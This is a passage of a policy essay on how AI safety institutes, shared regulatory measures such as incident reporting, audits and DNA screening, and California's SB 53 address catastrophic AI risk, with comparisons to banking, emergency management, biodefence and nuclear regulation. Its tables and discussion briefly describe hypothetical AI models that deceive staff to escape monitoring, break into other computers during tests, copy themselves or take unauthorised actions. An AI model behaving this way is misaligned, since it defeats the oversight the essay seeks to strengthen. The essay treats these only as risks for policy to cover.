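Critics have a good case that the security framing narrowed the American mandate on severe risk to misuse. It also makes secrecy easier to justify and gives the White House a reason to take charge. In 2026 the work became more secretive and the White House took charge, but models' hacking abilities also improved suddenly that year, which might have led any administration to do the same. The framing can't be the whole explanation, because Britain adopted it four months before the United States did, and its institute kept publishing and spent more on alignment.

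Money and control probably explain more of the difference. The British institute can afford a hacking team, a biology team and a loss-of-control team at once. With a budget of $10 million to $15 million, the American centre has to choose, and its supervisors will usually choose the danger that the president's advisers are currently discussing. An institute that could publish without its supervisors' approval would have some protection against this, because outsiders would see which tests it had stopped running.

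Dropping work on bias also gave fairness advocates less reason to defend the institutes' budgets or to object when officials restrict their reports. Companies may do so instead. In 2026, OpenAI asked for more money and support for the American centre. This help is useful, but OpenAI is one of the companies the centre exists to examine, and it may withdraw its support after an unfavourable report.

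### How to count institute staff

It makes more sense to count institute staff by task than by employer. A researcher who studies how to contain a deceptive model does the same work in a government institute as in a non-profit, and should be counted as working directly on catastrophic risk. A tester who measures how much models help people work with pathogens does work that catastrophic-risk specialists would otherwise want done. Someone writing standards for office chatbots contributes almost nothing to reducing catastrophic risk.

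Suppose, using invented numbers, that the British institute has 100 people on misuse, 50 on loss of control and 50 on other subjects, while the American centre has 45, 5 and 10. Count the British work on each risk in full. Count the American work at half, because researchers elsewhere can't build on results they can't read. Suppose also that 300 specialists outside government are split evenly between the two risks. On the usual rule of thumb, the value of an added person, starting from 100, changes as follows:

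| Case | Effort on misuse | Value of an added person | Effort on loss of control | Value of an added person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No institutes | 150 | 100 | 150 | 100 |
| American centre only | 172.5 | 87 | 152.5 | 98 |
| Both institutes | 272.5 | 55 | 202.5 | 74 |

The institutes make misuse much less neglected. They also help with loss of control, which the security agencies barely address, but nearly all of that help comes from a single British institute. If a new British government ended that work, loss of control would be almost as neglected as it would be without any institutes. Someone deciding whether to work on it should therefore give the British effort less weight than its current size suggests.

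Two corrections lower these figures further. Some headcounts of the catastrophe field probably include institute staff already, so adding them again would count them twice. Institutes also recruit from the field. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies the same dangers, before joining the American institute in 2024. His move gave the government an expert without increasing the number of people working on the problem. Such a move can add access to unreleased models and to officials, but the halt on publication and the rapid turnover of directors have made that access less valuable.

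The British and American institutes also can't make a developer act when their tests show that a model is unsafe. The developer decides what to do unless another part of government steps in. Adding testers therefore reduces input neglect but does not narrow the coverage gap. Of the three bodies, only the EU AI Office could order a model withdrawn after a bad result, and it has the least experience running the tests.

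## Measures that serve several groups at once

A measure that several groups want for different reasons, such as a law or a testing institute, has more defenders than one aimed only at preventing catastrophe. Fairness advocates, for example, would probably fight harder for a testing institute's budget if the institute still served their goals. Other groups may also do much of the work of passing and enforcing a law, but catastrophe specialists benefit only if the final text still covers the dangers they worry about.

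### What makes a measure no-regret

A shared measure is no-regret if it is worth having whether present harms, misuse or loss of control turns out to be the worst problem. In each case, its total benefit must outweigh everything spent on it, including legislative time its sponsors could have used for something else.

A measure can have every group's support and still fail this test, because each group weighs the three cases by how likely it thinks they are. Suppose a measure costs 10 units and is worth 30 if present harms are the worst danger, 20 if misuse is, and nothing if loss of control is. A group that gives these cases probabilities of 25%, 25% and 50% expects a benefit of 12.5, so it would support the measure, as would any group that thinks loss of control is less likely. Every group could therefore support the measure, though all of them would regret it if loss of control proved the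 worst danger.

In a compromise, each side accepts something it doesn't want in order to get something it does. The June draft of the Great American AI Act, which traded state rules for federal ones, was a compromise. One way to tell a compromise from a measure that serves several groups is to ask whether each group would still want the measure if the rest of the deal fell through. A group that only tolerates a measure has little reason to defend it after getting what it wanted elsewhere, which is how exemptions for child safety could have split the coalition against the 2025 moratorium.

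In Transformer, Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recommends crisis planning, which comes closer to being a no-regret measure. Whatever its view of extinction risk, a government needs to know how it would respond to an AI-enabled attack on power or water supplies, and the same preparation would help officials notice early signs of something worse.

### Agreeing on a rule but not on the reason

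The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this kind of consensus an "incompletely theorized agreement" (*Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, 1994). People accept a particular result and a modest explanation for it but leave the deeper principle open. For example, some people want to protect endangered species for their own sake, others to keep ecosystems stable, and others because an obscure plant might yield a medicine, but they can all support the same law. Sunstein thinks such agreements also make defeat easier to accept, because the losers lose one decision and can still argue for their principles next time.

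Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied the idea to AI policy. They proposed that researchers worried about near-term and long-term problems cooperate on selected projects without settling their differences. They also cautioned that such an agreement may be brittle, may be only a stopgap, and may amount to vague goodwill with no concrete policy.

Sunstein also notes that people can agree on a general principle while disagreeing about what it requires. Legislators have often created regulatory agencies this way, agreeing that rules should be "feasible" or "reasonable" and leaving someone else to work out the details. Agreements on "incident reporting" and "independent audits" are just as vague until somebody specifies what a company must report or what an auditor must check. Sunstein (1995) observes in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that judges who disagree about an abstraction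 move to something more particular. Advocates of AI rules could do the same by negotiating over a list of reportable events instead of the value of transparency.

California's SB 53 shows that groups with different priorities can agree on a detailed bill. According to a California Legislature analysis, its sponsors were Economic Security California Action, which works mainly on economic policy; Encode, an advocacy group; and the Secure AI Project, which focuses on severe AI risks.

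Agreement can also preserve old mistakes. The seven members of the US Sentencing Commission could not agree on the purpose of punishment, so they based their guidelines mainly on average past sentences. Sunstein warns that a rule made this way may carry over ignorance or prejudice. SB 53 partly turned existing company practice into law. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill set no particular standards for developers' safety plans, so weak company practices could become law.

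### Five candidates

The table shows what each group could gain from five measures that several groups might support.

| Measure | Fairness and consumer advocates | Companies | Security officials | Catastrophe-focused groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Evidence for lawsuits and new rules | One set of expectations for all competitors | Early notice of attacks | Time to act before a failure grows |
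| Whistleblower protection | Inside knowledge of harmful products | Little, except problems caught sooner | Information, but with a risk of leaks | A view into laboratories before release |
| Independent audits | Outside checks for bias | Evidence of care to show customers and insurers | Assurance about suppliers | Outside checks on safety claims |
| Security of model weights | Fewer stolen copies without safeguards | Protection of a very valuable asset | Fewer models in rivals' hands | Barriers to theft and to self-copying |
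| Screening of DNA orders | Almost nothing | Fairer competition for careful suppliers | Harder access to dangerous pathogens | A barrier that doesn't depend on any AI company |

Only incident reporting and audits offer something substantial to all four groups. Arnold and Toner recommend both, along with better measurement of AI systems, public-sector expertise, disclosure and clear liability.

California, New York and Illinois now require developers of frontier models to report serious incidents, though California's reports are confidential. Arnold and Toner wanted to go further, with a public tracking system like those in aviation and cybersecurity, backed by government funding and investigators.

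California also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. If such an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to the company punishing them, the company must prove with clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the disclosure. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who raised a concern. A fairness researcher at the same company gets these protections only if their job includes those risks, and otherwise must rely on general employment law. Connecticut also protects frontier developers' staff, but the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, includes no such protection.

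Only Illinois has a firm legal basis for independent audits, although California and Massachusetts are working on their own versions. Arnold and Toner suggest allowing federal agencies to buy certain AI systems only if outside auditors have certified them. A public board could supervise the auditors, as one already does for auditors of listed companies. Groups working on fairness and on catastrophic risk could share the rules on auditors' independence but would still need different tests.

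Model-weight security is the least regulated area, since American developers still largely set their own standards. The four groups' interests also differ here. Security officials may want to restrict access to a model as tightly as possible, but people studying bias or loss of control need enough access to test it.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

DNA screening has the broadest support of any measure against catastrophic misuse. Laboratories buy much of their DNA from companies that make it to order. Companies that screen compare each order with a list of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. This helps whether an attacker learned from a textbook, a colleague or a chatbot, and it would also hinder an AI system that tried to order DNA itself. There is therefore a good case for calling it a no-regret measure, although fairness advocates have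 no particular reason to campaign for it.

In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) credits progress on screening to an unusual combination of national-security concern in both parties, industry support for legal requirements, and biosecurity incidents. The companies have a commercial reason to support such requirements. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, notes that responsible suppliers have had to compete with firms that skip safeguards.

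On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national screening policy, 15 months after the deadline in an earlier executive order. It will take full effect in October 2027. Recipients of federal money for life-science research must then buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. According to NTI, suppliers must:

- run every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, through software that NIST has verified
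- verify their customers
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

A benchtop machine must block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can put the whole institution's compliance in question, and violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

Privately funded buyers are exempt. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to them, and the largest American suppliers support a law covering the whole market. But this Congress has little time left to pass either bill, and NTI is already asking for a combined bill in the next one.

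The policy also has technical gaps. 王方 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a *Science* article, reports several biosecurity experts' reactions. Drew Endy of Stanford called verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worried that very short orders escape screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy applies only in the United States and leaves out benchtop machines already in use. Hopkins is more hopeful about other countries, because suppliers abroad may adopt American standards to keep selling to American customers.

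*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, by Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) of the biosecurity non-profit Sentinel Bio, warns that new ways of assembling DNA and more capable AI agents may defeat many current screening methods. Its target for 2030 is that more than 80% of providers screen both orders and customers. That requires securing benchtop machines, yet as far as the three can tell, "not a single person works on this full-time". Even a measure that security officials, companies and both parties support can have a part that nobody works on full-time.

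### Two reporting duties compared

Incident reporting appeals to all of these groups, so it is a good test of whether people who support a measure by name also agree on what it should require. A hypothetical consumer-protection law might require a company that sells an AI product to tell the state attorney general within 30 days about any injury, financial loss or unlawful discrimination that a customer blames on the product. SB 53 contains a real reporting duty written for catastrophes, and AGORA has the law's full text.

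The consumer duty applies to whoever sells the product, which may be a small firm using another company's model, while SB 53's reporting duty applies to whoever trained the frontier model. SB 53 covers these developers whatever their revenue, but only large ones face a penalty for failing to report. Members of the public may also send reports to California, but officials don't have to review those reports.

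The deadlines differ too. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Thirty days may be fine for a wrongly refused refund but is far too long for a model that is still spreading. Neither duty makes a company look for incidents, so a developer with poor monitoring has less to report. SB 53 requires a large developer's published framework to describe how it identifies incidents, but sets no standard for the method.

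Consumer reports go to an office that can sue for compensation, while SB 53 reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which can pass them to other authorities. SB 53 reports are exempt from California's public-records law, and the public will get only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027. That protects sensitive information but gives consumer advocates little evidence for a campaign.

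The largest difference is in what counts as an incident.

| Event | Invented consumer duty | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot encourages a customer to self-harm, and the customer is injured | Reportable | Not normally reportable |
| Hiring software discriminates against applicants | Reportable if the duty treats applicants as customers | Not reportable |
| A thief copies a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | Not reportable | Not reportable |
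| During a test, a model breaks into another company's computers, and nobody is hurt | Not reportable | Reportable only if the model also deceived its developer in a way that raised catastrophic risk |
| A model in internal use deceives staff to escape monitoring | Not reportable | Reportable if it materially raises catastrophic risk |

The consumer duty covers nothing in the last three rows, because those rows concern models that have no customers. A legislator could accurately call it an AI incident-reporting law, but a catastrophe specialist who supported it for that reason would have gained almost nothing. Risk assessments have the same problem. According to Babwah Brennen, California was considering a bill in July to require them before the release of companion chatbots. An assessment of sexual content and self-harm would be worth having, but it wouldn't show whether the underlying model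 could evade its developer's control.

SB 53 does better on internal use. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. But they don't have to report most near misses. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* shows that late amendments made weight theft and loss of control reportable only if they cause death or bodily injury, and a California Assembly analysis lists the same conditions. A model deceiving its developer is the only event that must be reported even if no one was hurt.

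Developers would have to report a harmless escape only if it also involved deception, which undermines the main reason catastrophe specialists want reporting. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* (2025) explains that governments need to know about critical incidents so that they can intervene before the danger grows. If one escape in 100 injured somebody, there would be an average of 99 harmless escapes before the first injury, and the state might not learn of any of them.

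One reporting law could serve both purposes if it had two lists of events, two deadlines and a single place to send reports. Most of its supporters would come from fairness groups, and specialists would list the near misses that others would not think to include. Before endorsing any reporting bill, specialists could ask whether it would have required a report about the attack on Hugging Face.

### What nobody else demands

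Some measures have no such partners. Their absence is most noticeable in four areas:

- **Authority to halt training.** Security officials have already delayed releases and restricted access to models. Stopping a training run would protect against an AI system that becomes dangerous before release, but it would cost the developer dearly, and a model still in training has no customers for consumer advocates to protect.
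- **Limits on internal deployment.** Companies use their newest models to write code and do research before outsiders can see them. SB 53 asks for summaries of the risk but doesn't restrict the use.
- **International verification.** Countries would need a way to check each other's compliance with any limit on AI development. Security officials would like to inspect rivals but have good reasons to resist inspection themselves, and companies fear losing trade secrets.
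- **Preparation for loss of control.** General crisis planning covers an attack on a power grid. It may not settle who would find and shut down copies of a model running on rented computers in several countries.

Neglect is probably concentrated in the four measures that other groups don't share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 240 of 300 specialists work on the five shared measures and 60 on the four unshared ones, and that other groups add 400 people to the shared ones. That averages 128 people per shared measure and 15 per unshared one. If the measures are equally valuable, an added person does about 8.5 times as much good on an unshared one, under the usual rule of thumb that a person's added value is inversely proportional to the number already working on the measure. Unshared work is harder because it has fewer allies, but this would cancel the advantage only if it cut an added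 person's effectiveness to about 12% of what it would otherwise be.

The measures aren't equally valuable, and some may lack support for good reason. International verification might fail technically, and a badly designed power to halt training could protect favoured companies. Still, the other groups' incentives offer an ordinary explanation for these four gaps. The measures do have some support. The FRONTIER Act includes an emergency power to halt a model, and most Americans tell pollsters that human control matters. But the measures lack an organised group that would notice if negotiators removed them.

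Specialists shouldn't abandon the shared measures, though, because parts of these popular policies are still neglected, such as near-miss reporting and rules for benchtop DNA synthesizers. Someone who works on those parts can use the support that others have already built, and adds much more than another person making the general case for transparency.

### Unnamed risks and mild measures

Agreement on a rule can depend on not stating the reason for it. The head of CeSIA has described a submission to an international consultation by about ten civil-society groups, most of which had signed a call for limits on dangerous AI. The drafters worried that officials who disagreed with a named risk would dismiss the letter, so they named none, not even cyberattacks. CeSIA declined to sign and sent its own submission. Officials may be more willing to consider a letter that names no risks, but it gives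 them no reason to prefer a rule on near misses to one on refunds.

Sunstein's defence of silence mainly concerns judges, who must decide many cases quickly and lack a democratic mandate to impose large theories. He says democratic politics has no such restriction, and that the women's and environmental movements relied on ambitious principles. Advocates for AI rules are in the same position as those movements, so they can state their reasons even when their allies don't share them.

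A law can name a danger even if its supporters disagree about how likely that danger is. SB 53's findings mention loss of control and biological attacks, and its list of incidents includes a model that deceives its developer. Economic Security California Action could support that text without estimating the chance of extinction. Naming a danger also lets later legislators see what an amendment would remove, but it doesn't guarantee that they will keep the text, as the late changes to SB 53's definitions show.

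The other danger is that officials treat a mild shared measure as the final answer. Governor Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025), and OpenAI offered Illinois's law as an alternative to stricter rules in Massachusetts. The carbon-tax experiments suggest stating plainly what a mild measure leaves undone, and SB 53 partly does this. Its findings acknowledge that smaller developers' models may one day need further legislation, and the law requires the state to review its definitions every year. Neither provision addresses whether the reporting rule leaves out too many near misses.

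Illinois added its yearly audits less than a year after California passed SB 53, which is evidence that a mild law need not prevent further legislation. But several groups wanted audits, and no state has yet built on SB 53 to limit what a developer may do with a model inside its own laboratory.

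## What earlier fields of regulation show

AI policy is too young for anyone to know whether a field that mostly handles everyday harms will also prevent a rare disaster. Banking, emergency management, biodefence and nuclear power offer older evidence. In each, a large body of regulators or officials had worked for years before a disaster showed how much of their work applied to it.

### Banking before 2008

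Few industries had as many supervisors as banking did before the financial crisis. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, counted almost a dozen federal regulators and hundreds of state ones in *Financial Regulation* (2009). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had about 50 examiners working inside Citibank from 2005, and 40 economists and mathematicians with doctorates helped check banks' risk models (OCC, 2010).

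Most of these people watched individual banks. Andrew Crockett, then head of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Basel institution that serves central banks, told a conference of supervisors that this was not enough (Crockett 2000, *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability*). In Crockett's terms, micro-prudential supervision tries to keep each bank from failing, mainly to protect its depositors, while macro-prudential supervision tries to limit the damage to the economy when large parts of the financial system fail together.

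Suppose 100 banks each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more banks fail in the same year is about one in 13 million. If all 100 hold the same assets and so fail together, that chance is one in 100. A supervisor who examines each bank separately sees a 1% risk in both cases.

A bank that lends less in a recession protects itself, but if every bank does so, the recession deepens and more of their existing loans go bad. Crockett added that supervisors' measures tended to show the least risk near the peak of a boom, when asset prices were high and the danger was greatest.

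Supervisors concentrated on single banks partly because the law often required them to protect depositors and partly because their tools worked on one institution at a time. Those tools did not transfer well to the whole system. *Making macroprudential concerns operational* (BIS, 2004) complained that the available system-wide indicators only added up figures for single institutions and did not show how risks were distributed. Crockett's successor, Knight (2006), in *Marrying the micro- and macroprudential dimensions of financial stability*, thought the wider view was gaining ground but still faced analytical, institutional and political obstacles.

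Before the 2008 financial crisis, no regulator in Britain or the United States was responsible for dealing with risks to the whole financial system. In Britain, the central bank studied threats to financial stability but did not act on them, while the Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised firms. The FSA's chairman, Adair Turner, acknowledged in *The Turner Review* (2009) that system-wide analysis "fell between two stools". GAO found that no American regulator was responsible for assessing risk across the whole system. Even the examiners inside Citibank had little power to look into its sister companies, which packaged subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit) into securities. Citibank had promised to fund some of these deals if short-term investors withdrew, and when those investors did, the bank took on $25 billion of exposure.

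Banking regulation provides some evidence of displacement. Turner concluded that the FSA had focused too much on conduct, meaning how firms treat their customers, and warned that conduct work may crowd out work on banks' soundness when times are good. The specialists who worked on soundness spent much of their time introducing a new capital standard, Basel II, and too little on whether banks could survive a sudden loss of funding.

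But a staff shortage explains little of the failure. The American system of resident examiners was no better at preventing bank failures than Britain's lighter one, and Canada did better than either with few supervisors per bank. GAO's 2009 review of examination records found that American examiners had spotted many weaknesses in large institutions' risk management before the crisis. According to GAO, the examiners did not force changes, because the institutions looked financially strong and their managers had presented plans to improve.

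Better everyday lending rules might have made the 2008 crisis much less severe. The OCC testified in 2010 that basic standards for all mortgage lenders, covering income checks, down payments and low introductory rates, would have had this effect. The agency had an interest in blaming lenders it did not supervise, but evidence from Canada gives the claim some support. Canadian law required insurance on mortgages with a down payment below 20%, and subprime loans made up about 2.5% of the Canadian market, compared with about 20% of new American mortgages at the 2006 peak. A rule that keeps a family from taking a loan it cannot repay also protects whoever holds the loan. Bank supervision before 2008 was a weak substitute for supervision of the whole financial system, but better lending rules could have made it a stronger one.

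After the 2008 financial crisis, governments gave specific bodies the job of watching the financial system as a whole. In 2010 Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, in which the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the financial regulators do this together, and Britain later gave a similar task to a committee of the Bank of England. Regulators also began testing whether the largest banks could withstand the same hypothetical recession. These tests rely on data and examiners that ordinary supervision already had, so the supervision of individual banks began to support oversight of the whole system once someone had a mandate to use it that way.

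A body with such a mandate can still spend its time on other things. *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) describes a September meeting that covered household finances, fraud and efforts to simplify bank supervision, as well as a quarterly review that found the system resilient. If Crockett was right about booms, that finding is weak evidence of safety. The council also approved a budget of $9.3 million for 2027, which understates the effort because its member agencies also supply staff.

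### Emergency management after 2001

Unlike bank supervisors, American emergency managers had a mandate that covered the disaster in question. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, President Carter created the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in 1979 after problems with the response to the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. FEMA took over work that more than 15 agencies had shared. In 2003 it became part of the Department of Homeland Security, which Congress had created in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

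Much more money then became available, mostly for terrorism preparedness. GAO reported in *Homeland Security* (2005) that the department had given states and localities $11.3 billion in four years. In 2005 Congress provided almost $2.4 billion for first responders through three terrorism programmes and about $960 million through all-hazards programmes. Two of the terrorism programmes had grown from about $130 million in 2001 to nearly $2 billion.

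Most of this should have helped with hurricanes too. The department had listed 36 capabilities that responders needed, such as search and rescue, and GAO found that 30 of them applied to every kind of emergency. Five of the other six concerned preventing attacks. Department officials estimated that about 80% of the necessary tasks would be the same across their 15 disaster scenarios. In the earlier model, s is the share of other work that also protects against the rare disaster. These figures imply an s of about 0.8, four times the highest value assumed for AI.

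Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005, 19 days after GAO released its findings. In *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), a House select committee described why preparing for terrorism had helped so little with the hurricane. New Orleans had asked to use a federal grant to buy cheap flat-bottomed boats for flood rescues, and officials refused because the boats did not fit the grant's terrorism rules. Alabama held about 50 training exercises a year, and state officials said nearly all of them had to include a terrorist threat, although hurricanes were much more likely there.

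FEMA itself had weakened by the time Katrina struck. About 500 of its roughly 2,500 posts were vacant, and eight of its ten regional directors were temporary. A national response team of about 125 people had once trained together regularly, but the money ran out after 2002, and within two years the teams were little more than lists of names. FEMA's director, Michael Brown, said its core operating budget had fallen by 14.8% since it joined the department. Department officials disputed this, saying much of the money had moved with functions transferred to other offices.

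Planners had anticipated a hurricane like Katrina. FEMA had funded an exercise called Hurricane Pam, which imagined a major hurricane hitting New Orleans, but the committee heard that FEMA staff lost the money to attend some of the follow-up workshops. In April 2005 the president of the National Emergency Management Association told a House subcommittee that if a hurricane season like that of 2004 came in five years, "we will fail the way we are going". The failure came four months later, when Katrina struck.

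Preparation for terrorism, another rare disaster, displaced preparation for hurricanes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says to Scrap FEMA*, a Senate inquiry also accused the administration of focusing on terrorism at the expense of disaster preparedness. However, the House committee noted that FEMA's response was in some respects greater than ever before, so the storm might have overwhelmed a stronger agency too. A former official also pointed out that the grants paid for $925 million of communications equipment in 2004, which responders could use in any emergency. Congress might never have provided that money without the attacks of 2001.

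After Katrina, the Department of Homeland Security allowed states to spend terrorism grants on natural catastrophes, but only if the spending also built capabilities related to terrorism. Congress went further in October 2006, when it returned preparedness work to FEMA and restricted the department's power to take functions away again. In AI policy, too, the share of work that could transfer to catastrophic risk may be much larger than the share that does. A security agency's testers might have most of the skills needed to study loss of control but be unable to use them because their budget or instructions cover only hacking.

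### Biodefence after the anthrax letters

In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five Americans. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, calculated that federal spending on biological weapons prevention and defence rose from $1.3 billion in the 2001 budget year to $5.0 billion in 2002. The health department's share rose ninefold. *Avoiding the Plague*, from the defence think tank CSBA, puts the total by 2007 at about $8 billion a year, roughly 330% more than before the attacks after inflation.

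Most US biodefence money paid for ways to cope with an attack, such as vaccines, drugs, stockpiles and detectors. Less than 2% went to activities that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts as prevention. The work gradually expanded to cover natural outbreaks. The government planned to spend about $5.5 billion on civilian biodefence in 2013, of which about $5.0 billion was for programmes that also had other goals.

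In 2006 Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority to support vaccines and drugs against both deliberate attacks and natural pandemics. In 2020 the agency used its experience of contracting with manufacturers to finance several COVID-19 vaccines. In 2022 the government protected people against mpox with a vaccine it had bought in case of an attack with smallpox, a related virus. Few companies would have developed such a vaccine without a government buyer, so biodefence spending paid for something that pandemic planners would otherwise have had to fund.

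But the country was badly prepared for other parts of the pandemic, which eventually killed more than a million Americans. The first test kits from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were faulty, which delayed testing for weeks in February 2020. The government had also not fully replaced the tens of millions of respirator masks it gave out from the national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic. By early 2020 the stockpile held roughly 1% of the 3.5 billion masks that officials thought the country would need in a severe year-long pandemic.

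Preparations for a biological attack carried over to a pandemic where the two dangers had similar needs. Both call for making new vaccines quickly. But anthrax, which had prompted the spending, doesn't spread from person to person, so preparing for it gave officials little reason to build up nationwide testing or months of protective equipment for every hospital.

Biodefence therefore complemented pandemic preparedness and substituted for part of it. It doesn't deserve all the credit for the vaccine success, because scientists had studied coronaviruses and messenger RNA for many years for other reasons. The evidence for displacement is weaker. State and local health departments lost many staff after the 2008 recession, but falling tax revenue explains the cuts without any competition from biodefence. In 2019, vaccine development was probably a much less neglected part of pandemic preparedness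 than masks or testing.

### Nuclear power before Three Mile Island

The central task of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was to prevent a release of radiation, and by 1979 it had more than 2,000 staff and oversaw about 70 American power reactors. Its case shows how a field that exists to prevent a disaster can still neglect one of the ways it could happen.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), known as the Kemeny Commission, traced the problem to engineers' understandable focus on the worst possible equipment failure. They took this to be a break in one of the huge pipes that carry cooling water, designed plants to withstand it, and assumed that a plant able to survive a large break could survive anything smaller.

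The assumption fails because large and small breaks need different responses. A large break leaves no time for people to act, so machines must respond automatically. A small one develops slowly, and its outcome may depend on whether operators understand it. On 28 March 1979 a valve at Three Mile Island stuck open and let cooling water escape. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor core melted. According to the Kemeny Commission, nothing in the control room directly showed that the cooling water was turning to steam, and designers may have overlooked this because they were concentrating on large breaks.

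Four years earlier, the 1975 *Reactor Safety Study*, which Norman Rasmussen of MIT led for the NRC, had concluded that small leaks and routine malfunctions contributed more to the risk of a meltdown than large breaks did. Rasmussen's team traced chains of failures and multiplied their probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large break happens once in 10,000 years of running a reactor and a small leak once in 500, and that the safety measures fail one time in 100 in each case. Large breaks would then melt a core once in a million reactor-years and small leaks once in 50,000. Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer on the Kemeny Commission, stressed the finding about small leaks and malfunctions, and wrote in his *Supplemental View* that analysts had predicted an accident of this type before it happened.

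Pigford's objection is fair, but it only narrows what was neglected. Few people had turned the analysis into operator training, instruments or inspections. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power, and they found the fault in time. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors urged it to send plants new instructions, but none reached Three Mile Island before the accident.

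The Kemeny Commission also blamed the volume of regulation. Companies and the NRC spent immense effort on showing that plants met complex rules, and came to treat meeting them as the same thing as safety. Both the work on large breaks and the paperwork took attention from smaller failures, which is displacement within a single field. But the work on large breaks also partly substituted for work on smaller failures, because the concrete and steel building around the reactor, built to contain a large break, kept nearly all the radiation inside during a small one.

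After the Three Mile Island accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission demanded better operator training and control rooms, and the industry founded an institute to inspect plants and share reports of problems. AI developers could also overlook smaller failures if they test hardest for the most dramatic attack. A model that takes slightly unauthorised actions during internal use may be more like the stuck valve in that accident, and a framework written around bioweapons might have no procedure for it.

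### Conditions that seem to matter

The table compares the four fields just before disaster struck.

| Condition | Banking, 2007 | Emergency management, 2005 | Biodefence, 2019 | Nuclear power, 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate names the rare risk | No regulator had to assess the whole system | Yes, but terrorism came first in practice | Yes, for natural pandemics | Yes, though designs centred on large breaks |
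| Staff assigned to it | Some analysts, with no power to act | Many posts vacant, response teams unfunded | Many for vaccines, few for masks | Many for large breaks, few for operators' errors |
| Tools transfer | Poorly: single-bank figures added up | Well in principle, but grant rules got in the way | Well for vaccines, poorly for masks and tests | Well for the containment building, poorly for control rooms |
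| Main relation to the rare risk | Weak substitute, some displacement | Displacement | Complement and partial substitute | Displacement within the field, partial substitute |

A mandate that names the risk helps, but three of the four fields had one and still failed in some way. Such a mandate seems to work best when it names a particular duty. The 2006 law required a biomedical agency to prepare vaccines and drugs for natural pandemics as well as attacks, and vaccines were the part of the response that went well. FEMA's "all hazards" mandate covered every kind of disaster, so its superiors could favour terrorism without openly violating it. For AI, a mandate to study "severe risks" would be easier to divert to other priorities than a duty to test every new frontier model for attempts to evade its developer's control.

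Assigned staff matter because people will otherwise do whatever their managers ask about most often. In three of the fields, somebody had described the danger before the disaster: Crockett in banking, the Hurricane Pam planners in emergency management and Rasmussen's team in nuclear power. But nobody had both the duty and the budget to act on their findings. More researchers might have produced more warnings without changing much. This supports the earlier argument that adding people to a field does not by itself close a coverage gap.

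A tool developed for one danger is useful against another only if both require it. A rough test is to list what each danger requires before and during an event, as GAO did with its 36 capabilities, and then check whether the rules allow staff to use the shared items against either danger. The second step is necessary because, based on GAO's list alone, one would have expected a good response to Katrina, and the response was poor.

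Banking suggests a fourth condition, that regulators be willing to act while things are going well. Examiners had the evidence and the legal tools, but hesitated to press profitable institutions. A government that receives a worrying test result on a popular AI model would face the same difficulty, and would also fear falling behind another country.

### What four cases cannot establish

These four fields are a biased sample, because disasters led people to study them. Suppose 40 fields combine ordinary regulation with a rare risk, and ordinary regulation is enough in 36 of them. Investigators who examine only the other four will find that it failed every time, even though it worked in 90% of fields. Successful prevention attracts little study, and people who notice it may doubt it was necessary. Governments and companies spent heavily on fixing computers before the year 2000, little went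 wrong, and people still argue about whether the work prevented a disaster or the danger was exaggerated.

The conditions also come from the same cases they are supposed to explain, so they are hypotheses to test in AI policy. All four fields had several faults at once, and we cannot know how differently Katrina would have gone with a fully staffed FEMA, or the 2008 crisis with a council monitoring the whole financial system. Reorganisation may matter less than it appears to in hindsight. GAO found that the financial crisis hit most countries regardless of how their regulators were structured, including countries that had already put supervision under a single body.

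Hindsight also affects judgements about success. In 2009 Turner thought that Spain's banks might have done comparatively well because a Spanish rule made them build up reserves in good years. Three years later Spain had to ask other euro countries for up to €100 billion to rescue its banks.
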